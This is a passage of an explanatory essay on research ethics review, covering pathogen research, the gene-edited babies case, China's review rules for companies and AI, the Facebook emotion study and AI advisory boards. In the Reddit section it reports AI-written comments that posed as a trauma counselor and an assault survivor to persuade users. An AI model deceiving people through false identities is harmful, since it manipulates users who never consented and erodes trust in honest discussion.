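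GAO asked HHS to publish the results of its risk reviews, the precautions researchers took, and the number of such projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but said it would work toward transparency. GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

Reviewers of dangerous pathogen research have better reasons for secrecy than an IRB has. Fully explaining why an experiment is dangerous could help someone repeat it, and reviewers who receive death threats may reasonably want privacy. But neither reason justifies hiding how many projects a panel considered and how many it refused. If the public had known in 2020 that the panel was receiving almost no cases, Congress could have asked why.

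The July policy is an improvement as written. The new federal body must name its members and report on its recommendations every year, leaving out information that would endanger security or reveal business secrets. Outsiders will be able to judge its work only if it doesn't leave out too much.

### Deadlines and bills at the end of 2026

The government gave itself 90 days to create the federal review body and 120 days to issue detailed guidance to institutions. Both periods had ended by December 2026, whether counted from the policy's approval or its publication eight days later. But under another passage of the policy, agencies have 180 days to issue their guidance, which would extend the deadline into January 2027. Universities also have until January to set up their local committees.

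The NIH confirmed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the suspended projects would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. A tuberculosis researcher whose work turns out to be allowed could have lost a year and a half by then.

Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board whose decisions bind federal agencies, which would remove the weakness of a purely advisory body. But this bill, too, is about federal funding, so a company spending its own money could carry on even if Congress passed it. It would not bind laboratories abroad either. In *Beyond Fauci*, Patnaik (2026) describes oversight as "overwhelmingly national and fragmented." In November, governments negotiating in Geneva over sharing pathogen samples had not yet worked out any language on biosecurity.

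### From weighing an experiment to forbidding it

For most of their history, American review boards have judged research case by case. According to Nextgov, the first of the three principles Bhattacharya listed behind the 2026 policy is instead that "there are categories of research too risky to pursue."

In case-by-case review, the researcher knows the project best and can describe its benefits in detail, while the harm is an unlikely disaster that nobody can reliably quantify. Reviewers in her field will tend to give her the benefit of the doubt, a weakness that this kind of review has never solved. A ban helps by letting them refuse without proving that this particular virus would have escaped. A requirement of honest consent could have stopped the Tuskegee study in the same way.

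It is also much easier to refuse a grant than to suppress a finished paper. The bird flu experiments sought two of the seven outcomes, so a ban applied at the funding stage would have denied them federal money and spared the NSABB the choice it faced in 2012.

However, a footnote to the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research still requires reviewers to weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm. A committee applying the definition therefore has to ask much the same question as before, but the answer now determines whether the project is forbidden or allowed. This leaves less room for the kind of compromise that boards are good at, in which a researcher gets approval after agreeing to use a weaker strain.

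The ban also gives scientists more reason to understate risk. Under the old rules, a scientist who declared that her project was risky faced paperwork and delay, but almost certainly got her funding. Now she may lose the project. Some scientists will drop dangerous ideas, which is the ban's purpose, but others will describe the work in milder terms or persuade themselves that the risk is not "substantial." Random audits are therefore more important than before, but the policy sets no minimum number.

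A ban also cannot prevent surprises. If a virus becomes more contagious by accident, a biologist who stops within 24 hours has obeyed the rules, but she still has the virus in her freezer. A review committee with the power to act quickly still needs to check the containment, decide whether to destroy the virus, and settle what she may publish.

Forbidding federal money for an experiment makes private money more attractive to anyone determined to run it. Rebuilding an extinct virus is now on the list of prohibited outcomes, but a company with no federal funding could still pay a Canadian university to do it.

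## The gene-edited babies and China's ethics review rules for companies

Most American limits on dangerous research depend on federal funding. In 2023, Chinese ministries issued rules that require ethics review of risky research, including at private companies. In 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen who had his own companies, had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. He claimed to have ethics approval, but investigators found that the approval was forged.

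### A professor with companies of his own

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology. His background was in physics, he had no license to practice medicine, and he had published one paper on CRISPR, the tool he used to edit genes. He also owned or held large stakes in at least seven genetics companies, according to *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021). The central government had selected him for the Thousand Talents Plan, its top science program, and his companies had received public money as well as Chinese and foreign investment.

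It is less clear who paid for the experiment. Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reports that provincial investigators concluded He Jiankui had raised the money himself. But *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* describes his financial connections and institutional support as still unclear. Officials had an interest in presenting the experiment as one man's private venture.

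He began assembling a team in June 2016. He wanted to make children resistant to HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter immune cells. The team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. One couple dropped out, five did not conceive, and two women became pregnant, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). One of the women had twin girls in 2018.

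The girls did not need the editing, because the team also washed the father's sperm before fertilization, which effectively prevents a man from passing on HIV. According to He's own data, neither twin had the exact deletion he wanted, and the procedure had changed other parts of their DNA. The twins may pass these changes on to their children.

### The approval that no committee gave

He Jiankui wrote in a manuscript that the ethics committee of Shenzhen HarMoniCare, a private women's and children's hospital, had approved the study in March 2017. He said his team had been told of a "comprehensive discussion of risks and benefits." The hospital denied reviewing the study and said the signatures were forged, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. The provincial investigators also found that the ethics documents were fake.

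If the hospital was telling the truth, its committee never saw the plan for the experiment and so did not misjudge it. A committee that read the papers would have found plenty of reasons to refuse. National guidelines from 2003 ruled out implanting an edited embryo. The consent form called the project "AIDS vaccine research." It mentioned that the editing might miss its target but did not explain what this could do to a child. The team also had not told the couples about safer ways to avoid passing on HIV.

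The couples also received fertility treatment, care and allowances worth about $40,000, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the couples could not easily get such treatment elsewhere. Any ethics board that took undue influence seriously should have worried about the offer.

Even a careful committee might have missed He's other deceptions. To get around the ban on treating people with HIV, his team had healthy people take the volunteers' blood tests. He probably did not tell many of the clinic's technicians and obstetricians about the study, and he did not tell the couples about his companies. The gene-therapy researchers at Penn had misled their review board in a similar way.

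Somebody could have exposed the forgery by asking the hospital whether the approval was genuine, but apparently nobody asked in time. The public trial registry did not help either, because He registered the study only on November 8, 2018, about twenty months after he began recruiting.

Other scientists had a better chance to stop He Jiankui. He had told many of his peers in several countries what he intended to do, and they could know without seeing a forged document that nearly everyone in their field opposed it. Chen and colleagues ask how he could still go ahead. This may be partly because none of these scientists had a clear duty to report him or an obvious office to report him to.

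### A conviction for practicing medicine

He announced the births on YouTube on November 25, 2018, and spoke at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong a few days later. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article celebrating "a historical breakthrough," then deleted it as condemnation spread. More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars signed a statement denouncing the experiment. The university dismissed He on January 21, 2019, the day the investigators published their findings.

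On December 30, 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two embryologists, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, pleaded guilty with him, as *Human genome editing* reports. One received two years in prison and the other an eighteen-month suspended sentence, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*.

The court convicted the three men of illegal medical practice and stressed that none of them had a doctor's license. Chen and colleagues explain that China then had no explicit, binding rules on altering the human genome, and that the 2003 guidelines lacked legal force. It is unclear what charge prosecutors could have brought against a licensed fertility doctor for the same experiment.

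The science ministry promised to improve the law and the review system. In May 2019 several leading Chinese ethicists called in *Nature* for a "reboot" of ethics governance, with proposals that included regulation, registration and monitoring, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

### A duty that does not depend on funding

The general rules came four years later. Ten government and scientific bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect that December. Regardless of who funds the work, the measures cover research on people, their samples and their data, research on animals, and other work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

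A company must set up an ethics committee if it works in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive" areas. The measures do not define "sensitive," so companies have some room to decide that the duty does not apply to them. A company without a suitable committee must commission another organization's committee to do any review the measures require.

If a company in Shanghai wants to rebuild an extinct animal virus for a vaccine, as Tonix did with horsepox in Canada, the project's leader first assesses the ethical risks. The application for ethics review must include the research plan, the funding source, any conflicts of interest, an emergency plan, and how the team will announce its results.

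The company's committee must have at least seven members, including scientists, experts in fields such as ethics and law, and people from other organizations. At least five must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must vote to approve the project. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. Once the project starts, the committee usually reviews it at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

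The committee must decide whether the project's risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits. Unlike an American IRB, it does not have to identify a volunteer who might be hurt, and no clause requires it to disregard the long-range effects of new knowledge. It could therefore refuse the virus project because the virus might escape or because somebody might misuse the published method.

### Seven kinds of research that need outside experts

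For some research, approval by the company's own committee is not enough. The 2023 measures list seven activities that also need a review by outside experts:

1. creating new species that could significantly affect human health, values or the environment
2. putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and letting them develop in an animal's womb
3. basic research that alters the genes of human eggs, sperm or early embryos
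4. clinical studies of brain implants for neurological or mental illness
5. developing systems that join people with computers and strongly affect their behavior, emotions or health
6. developing algorithms and applications that can mobilize public opinion or steer social attitudes
7. developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The company sends its committee's opinion to the provincial government or the responsible ministry, which appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of whom may be from the company's committee. Two-thirds of the panel must agree to approve the project, usually within 30 days. The company's committee then bases its decision on the panel's opinion and must check the project about every six months.

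The company has to register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of creating it, and each listed project within 30 days of approval. It must also report on both every year. These rules would have made He's fraud harder. For the early laboratory work on embryos, he would have had to forge the opinion of a government-appointed panel as well as a hospital's, and officials could have looked for the project on the platform. But a scientist who never applies for review will not be on the platform, so officials would need some other reason to look for him.

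Forging an approval, starting research without one and going beyond what the committee approved are violations. The measures set no fines or prison terms but refer to penalties in other laws, so the punishment for a violation depends on whether one of those laws covers the case. Anyone may report a violation to the company or to the authorities. The company is primarily responsible for investigating misconduct by its staff, but a higher authority takes over if the company or its managers are suspects.

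### The AI measures of 2026

The industry ministry published separate draft rules for AI in August 2025. The ministry and nine other departments adopted the final version on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*, and announced it on April 3. The rules took effect immediately but are still labeled a trial. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation.

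An AI developer's application must describe how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, and who is likely to use it. The committee considers the system's social value, fairness, transparency and privacy protections, and whether its logs would let somebody trace a failure. It must also ask whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation, and whether it can cope with extreme situations.

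Small firms can send their applications to new "service centers" that local governments or ministries may set up. A center may also carry out the outside review, but not for a project it has already reviewed. Geopolitechs describes ethics committees as compulsory for all companies that develop AI, but the translated text is narrower because it refers back to the 2023 rule about "sensitive" areas.

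The list for AI consists of the last three activities on the 2023 list. A system may not need the outside review if it already has to be registered or approved under China's rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and those rules include ethical requirements. Many of the most widely used AI products could qualify for this exception.

The list does not mention dangerous-capability tests, such as checking whether a model can break into computers. Regulators might treat a hacking agent as a highly autonomous system that creates safety risks, but that wording seems better suited to something like a self-driving car. If the list does not apply, the company's own committee would decide, or a service center would if the company has none.

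The government is still working out how to apply the measures. In May it started a pilot program in provinces with national AI industry zones, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported. On August 26 the ministry said it was organizing several cities to practice AI ethics review, according to the Beijing News (2026).

### What company committees do

There is very little public evidence of how ethics committees inside Chinese companies behave. The measures require committees to publish their procedures but not their decisions. Without a count of refusals, an outsider cannot tell whether a company's committee has ever stopped a profitable project.

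Most of what companies publish about their ethics committees consists of announcements. In June 2026 the social networking company Soul App said it had created a committee on AI ethics and governance, according to the Chinese news site The Paper (2026). Technology companies elsewhere have also announced ethics boards. An announcement is evidence that a committee exists, and perhaps that the company wants regulators to know it, but it doesn't show how the members vote.

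Supporters of ethics review also have doubts about it. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, told Zhang (2026), in *AI and Ethics*, that committees' competence is uneven and that researchers must not treat compliance as a formality. He was discussing medicine, where review committees have had much longer to develop than in AI. According to an official explanation of the AI measures, published in *China Electronics News*, AI companies lack technical methods, clear standards and tools for managing ethical risks.

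At the founding of a national society for science ethics in late November 2026, the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan said that the field had enough consensus but too little action. She argued that its principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete measures (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). This is a serious problem for a committee that must decide whether an algorithm is "controllable" enough, because two companies could give opposite answers about the same system and both claim to have followed the rules.

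### Binding the company and trusting it

China's rules address the largest gap in the American system. A company must submit to review even if it takes no grants, and the duty begins with research, well before there is a product for a regulator to license. Firms that alter viruses and firms that train AI models both have to consider people outside the laboratory. Cambridge did something similar for recombinant DNA, but only within the city.

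The system is weak because the company appoints, funds and staffs the committee. The measures require the company to protect the committee's independence and include some outsiders, but an employee who votes against the chief executive's favorite project still depends on the company for a job. Commercial boards have other clients, so they depend less on any one company. The outside panel is a real safeguard for listed projects because the government chooses its members. However, the company's committee decides whether a project is on the list, so a committee under pressure can avoid outside review by deciding that a project is not listed.

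The government's priorities are another problem. The expert panels must consider "the actual situation" of China's scientific development, which they could use to justify approving risky work in a field where the country wants to lead. Chen and colleagues argue that the drive for world firsts helped produce He's experiment. For AI, the lead regulator is the ministry responsible for industry, and the pilot program began in regions chosen for AI development.

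Political control also affects which harms count. The 2025 draft of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* requires the committees to confirm that a technology does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order," according to the introduction to a translation by CSET, an American research center. An application that helps people organize a protest could therefore face closer review than a model that can write computer viruses. A democracy could copy the general duty to seek review without copying this definition of harm.

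Chinese companies already have to send the government a report on their ethics committees' work by the end of March each year. Officials could use those reports to publish how many projects each committee considered, changed and refused, without revealing any company's secrets. Until they do, people outside the government will find it hard to tell whether the committees restrain companies or mainly produce paperwork.

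## Online experiments by Facebook and the University of Zurich

Most American websites can experiment on their users without asking an ethics committee, because the Common Rule mainly applies to federally funded research. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this changed the emotions they expressed. The public found out in June 2014, when a scientific journal published the results.

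In 2025 the University of Zurich faced similar anger after its researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on the discussion site Reddit. The researchers had first gone to the university's ethics committee, which had misgivings but no power to stop them.

### A week of altered news feeds

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, because friends usually write more than anyone could read. For the experiment, the company randomly chose users who viewed the site in English. In one group's feeds it hid some posts containing positive words, and in another's it hid some containing negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the feed loaded. Users could still see every post on their friends' own pages. Two comparison groups had a similar share of posts hidden, chosen without regard to emotion.

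Software then counted the emotional words in what these people wrote themselves, so the researchers never read the posts. The table shows the change in each type of word, in percentage points of all the words users wrote:

| Posts hidden | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | −0.1 | +0.04 |
| Some negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. The average user wrote roughly 200 words that week, so this came to about one word for every five users. Psychologists often divide an effect by the normal variation between people and call a result of 0.2 small. The effects here ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. The total amount people wrote changed more, falling by 3.3 percent when Facebook hid positive posts.

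Adam Kramer, the Facebook data scientist who ran the experiment, and his two co-authors argued that even tiny effects matter on such a large network. They estimated that the smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

A tiny average effect makes widespread harm unlikely, but it does not rule out serious harm to a few people. Word counts are also a crude measure of mood. Kramer and his colleagues mention only one condition for inclusion, using Facebook in English, so they probably did not exclude people with depression. The experiment also affected people outside it. For example, a woman who wrote about a death in her family might have heard nothing from a friend because Facebook had hidden her post from him.

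Nobody asked the users for specific consent. Kramer and his colleagues wrote that agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when opening an account constituted "informed consent." It did not meet the Belmont Report's standards for informed consent, because the users did not know the study existed and could not refuse to take part. Facebook could have asked for volunteers for an unspecified experiment and explained it a week later, which the report permits for low-risk studies.

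### Why Cornell's board did not review the experiment

Kramer's co-authors were Jeffrey Hancock, a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory, then his graduate student. According to Bit by Bit's *Further commentary*, Cornell's IRB reviewed almost all experiments by the university's researchers, while Facebook routinely ran large experiments without outside review.

The board decided it did not need to review this experiment. Cornell explained that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never users' data, so he was not directly engaged in research on people. The university described the two researchers' part as initial discussions, analysis of the results and help with writing. However, the published paper credits all three authors with designing the research. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post by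 the law professor James Grimmelmann on the blog The Laboratorium, compares the two accounts.

The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which required both a board's approval and informed consent. Susan Fiske, who edited it, had been worried about the ethics. She said the researchers had told her that Cornell's board had approved the study as work on an existing dataset, and she did not think the journal should "second-guess" the board. But the board had only decided that the project was outside its remit, and had never approved it.

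In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, Grimmelmann (2015) calls this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering." A university that must follow the rules avoids review by leaving enough of the work to a company that need not follow them. There is no proof that the Cornell researchers intended this. But if a board looks only at who handles the data, a professor can help plan an experiment that his university might not have let him run.

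A review at Cornell might not have protected the users. Cornell's board could have refused to let its own researchers take part, but it had no authority over Facebook. Levine points out in *What the Facebook mood experiment says about current research ethics* that Facebook might well have gone ahead without any scrutiny if Hancock had not taken part.

In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without retracting it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Inder Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not prevent researchers from using the company's data. He defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been "fully consistent" with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people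 opt out.

### Five reviewers whom Facebook would not name

In *Research at Facebook*, published in October 2014, the company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, conceded that Facebook should have considered other ways to study the question and said the project would have benefited from review by a wider and more senior group. He announced a panel of employees that would examine research on particular groups of people, on deeply personal matters such as emotions, or with academic partners.

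Two years later, Molly Jackman (2016) described how the system worked in *Research review at Facebook*. Suppose a Facebook data scientist wanted to find out whether hiding an ex-partner's photos helps people recover from a breakup. She would first take the idea to her research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve a routine product test, such as changing a button's color. Because breakups are deeply personal, this project would go to a group of five people with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. They would weigh its benefits against risks such as loss of privacy or harm to vulnerable people, and could consult outside experts. She could start only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that she had dealt with the possible harms.

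Unanimity is stricter than the majority vote an IRB needs. But the five were all Facebook employees, and managers decided which projects they saw. At a meeting where Jackman presented the system, Rey Junco, a professor of education, said such a board needed a member "who can't get fired," according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*.

The criteria also differed from an IRB's. Facebook's reviewers could count benefits to Facebook, whereas an IRB considers benefits to the subjects and the value of the knowledge. Jackman's account does not mention asking users for specific consent. The 2012 experiment concerned emotions and involved academics, so the new system would almost certainly have sent it to the group of five, but the group could have approved it without any users being told.

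Outsiders had little means of checking how well the procedure worked. Facebook declined to identify the five reviewers, according to a summary of press reports by the Benton Institute. Jackman did not say how many projects they had considered, changed or refused. When the company first promised better review, a commentator at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) welcomed its decision to keep publishing research but said it was impossible to assess the review. The 2016 account explained some of the procedure but gave no evidence that the group had ever stopped a study.

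### The Maryland law that nobody enforced against Facebook

Maryland already had a law that seemed to cover private experiments. The state passed House Bill 917 in 2002, the year after Ellen Roche died in a study at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, as published by FindLaw, prohibits research on a human subject unless it follows the federal regulations, even if those regulations would not otherwise apply.

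The office of the Maryland Attorney General, which strongly supported the bill, explains that the law covers all research in the state, whoever pays for it. The law also entitles anyone to see a review board's minutes, apart from confidential passages, and lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful research. If Facebook had used a board subject to this law, the public could have read the minutes of the board's discussions.

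In September 2014 Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, sent the state's Attorney General, Douglas Gansler, a ten-page complaint accusing Facebook and the dating site OkCupid of breaking the law. OkCupid had deliberately misled users about how compatible they were with potential dates. The professors wanted a court order to stop both companies from experimenting on users without informed consent, according to MediaPost's *Law Profs Say Facebook, OkCupid's Secret Experiments Violate Maryland Law*. They noted that Facebook still had not told its subjects about the experiment.

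Facebook replied that the law did not apply to it. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* sided with the company, arguing that Facebook had only wanted to improve its service, not to produce the "generalizable knowledge" that counts as research under the federal rules. It warned that, on the professors' reading, a blog that tested two headlines on its readers might need a review board.

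This defense works better for OkCupid than for Facebook, because OkCupid was testing its own matching system, while Kramer and his colleagues presented a general finding about how emotions spread between people. But Techdirt's worry about headlines is reasonable, since the federal definition does not depend on risk. In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) had interpreted the law as removing the limit on whose research the federal rules cover. Under that interpretation, the federal definition of research would still apply, and Facebook could still argue that its test did not meet the definition.

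CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reported that Gansler said his office would review the allegations. He does not appear to have taken either company to court, so no judge ruled on the claims. A case would have been difficult because the definition was disputed and because Facebook's lawyers could have argued that its data scientists, who worked in California, had not conducted research in Maryland.

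The law also leaves enforcement to the Attorney General's discretion. Under *Md. Code, Health-Gen. § 13-2004*, he "may" seek a court order, but he cannot do so if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted. The law was still in force in 2025. Maryland had closed the funding gap twelve years before the complaint, but this made little practical difference to Facebook's users because no official was prepared to test the law against the company.

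### AI-written comments on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta." Researchers from the University of Zurich used the forum for about four months to test whether AI could persuade people. Their accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

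The researchers compared three methods. In the simplest, the AI received only the post it was answering. In the second, it also received another model's estimates of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on what that person had written before. For the third, the researchers trained a model on earlier comments that won deltas, to match the forum's style.

A team member checked the comments for harmful content, but the AI's invented identities still included a trauma counselor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement, as 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed. The AI's instructions falsely stated that the Reddit users had given informed consent, according to iAfrica.

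The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan in 2024. The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization, a university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of The Washington Post. The committee told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. But the university said that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding," according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. By contrast, an American IRB reviewing a federally funded study could have made its changes a condition of approval.

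The forum's volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told the members and filed a complaint with the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was making formal legal demands, without explaining what they were.

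The researchers then decided not to publish. In a draft, they had reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. Some of that advantage may have come from lying, since the AI could invent whatever life story suited its argument, such as having survived an assault, while an honest human commenter could not. The researchers therefore could not easily separate the AI's skill at arguing from the effect of its false identities.

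Abandoning the paper denied the researchers a reward for deceiving people but did not help the people they had deceived. It also kept the full methods and data from people trying to defend forums against AI propaganda. It would have been better to recruit forum members who agreed to receive some AI-written replies over the following months, without knowing which ones. No one would then have confided in a fake trauma survivor, although the participants would probably have been more suspicious than usual, making the results less realistic.

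### Why companies that publish get the blame

Facebook's defenders argue that companies run tests like these every day and that critics notice only the few that companies publish. Schroepfer said that Facebook, like most companies, built its products on extensive experimentation. If publishing results causes a scandal and withholding them does not, a sensible company will withhold them. According to Relias Media's *Special Report*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, backed by other ethicists, responded to critics of Facebook's study in July 2014, warning that such criticism could drive experiments like this one underground.

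Meyer made a related argument the next year in the Colorado Technology Law Journal (2015). She calls it the "A/B illusion" when people object to a company comparing two versions of a product but would have accepted either version if the company had imposed it on everyone. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew what that did to their moods. The company learned something about the effect by testing it, and shared what it learned by publishing the results.

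This is a good argument against punishing publication, but a poor one against review. Most everyday tests concern things like the color of a button and don't need a committee's review. Some do need it because of what they do to people, whether or not the company publishes the results. Facebook's 2014 guidelines partly reflected this by selecting projects for review according to their subject. But they also required extra review for work with academics, so the same experiment could face more scrutiny if a professor was involved.

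A university researcher also has more to lose from a scandal than a company does. The Zurich team did not publish its paper, and its leader received a warning. Facebook's paper stayed in print, and the company designed its own reforms. Yet the Zurich researchers had at least asked an independent committee for its opinion.

The two cases would have required different reforms. If a law had required Facebook to consult a committee like Zurich's, the company could have ignored the advice. Giving Zurich's committee a veto could have stopped the Reddit experiment but would not have affected private companies. Neither reform would stop someone who wanted to influence voters or sell a product and did not intend to publish. According to the Zurich researchers' draft, users of the forum never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

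## Review boards proposed and tried for AI research

Zurich's ethics committee could advise the researchers who wanted to experiment on Reddit, but it could not stop them. Google and Axon, a maker of Tasers and police body cameras, set up outside boards on AI that likewise could only advise. Google's board lasted nine days and never met. Axon's lasted about four years and influenced several products, but most of its members resigned in 2022 after the company bypassed it. Stanford University has tried a stronger arrangement, in which researchers cannot collect certain grants until a panel has examined how their work might harm society.

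### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019), Google's president of global affairs, introduced eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher and a former deputy secretary of state. Google wanted their views on problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker did not mention any power for the council to stop a project or demand information about one.

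Two of the appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defense industry, and thousands of Google employees had protested against Google's work on military drone imagery, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On April 1 a group of employees published an open letter calling for her removal over views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the petition, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019).

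The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti declined his seat. Google closed the council on April 4, before it had met (AIwire, *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel*, 2019).

The employees had asked Google to remove one member, not to abolish the council. But Google had picked all eight members itself, and Walker had described no procedure for choosing or replacing them, so the company had no neutral way to settle the argument. The episode also showed that employees had more influence over Google than the council did, because the company needed 2,500 of its staff far more than it needed eight advisers.

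### Axon's board and the Taser drones

Axon's board had a dozen members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. They knew they could only advise, and Axon sometimes rejected their advice. But in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine of them listed the board's achievements. Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, and promoted legislation on license-plate readers. The members also learned what the company was thinking of making, and could warn legislators and the public about it.

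Axon's AI ethics board spent more than a year considering drones armed with Tasers. Axon wanted to run a small pilot in which police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. A few weeks before members of the board resigned, it voted eight to four against the pilot. The members thought Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also told the company what controls a responsible pilot would need.

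On June 2, 2022, less than ten days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, with cameras and AI that would watch for a shooting. The board had never considered this use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6, and Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022).

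The resignations achieved in a day what the vote had not, but the board could not use that leverage again, and Axon was free to design its successor. In September 2022 Axon announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its executive vice presidents, to advise on "a limited number of products per year." A year later The Markup could find no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports had disappeared. Axon was still exploring armed drones and had meanwhile bought a company that made military ones.

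Axon took up facial recognition again in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial with the company of body cameras that could recognize faces (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Friedman worried that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. Smith described the trial as "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. He seems to have used the word "research" to reassure people, though at a university, calling a project research brings it before an ethics board.

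### Stanford's condition on grants

Most AI researchers at Stanford do not need an IRB's approval, because they study algorithms and not people, but nearly all of them need research funding. In 2020 a group of professors persuaded the university's main AI institute to make its grants depend on an Ethics and Society Review. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year.

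Applicants to one funding program, including a team that wanted to develop a noninvasive way of measuring stress at work, had to submit a short statement on how their project might harm society, particular groups or other parts of the world, and what they would do about it. The program judged the science first and sent only the proposals it wanted to fund to a review panel. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals and asked some applicants for a further response. The program released the money only after the review had ended.

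The stress researchers recognized that oppressive employers or governments could use their technology for surveillance, but they promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and a written reply, it accepted the researchers' promise to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper about the project. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from buying a version without the protections.

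The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. Researchers from 23 of those projects answered a survey, and all were willing to go through the review again. Fifty-eight percent felt it had influenced the design of their research.

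The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change, and only two of those four described a significant one. An engineer who studied well-being in buildings said the team might reorganize the whole project around privacy. Six others were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to influence it.

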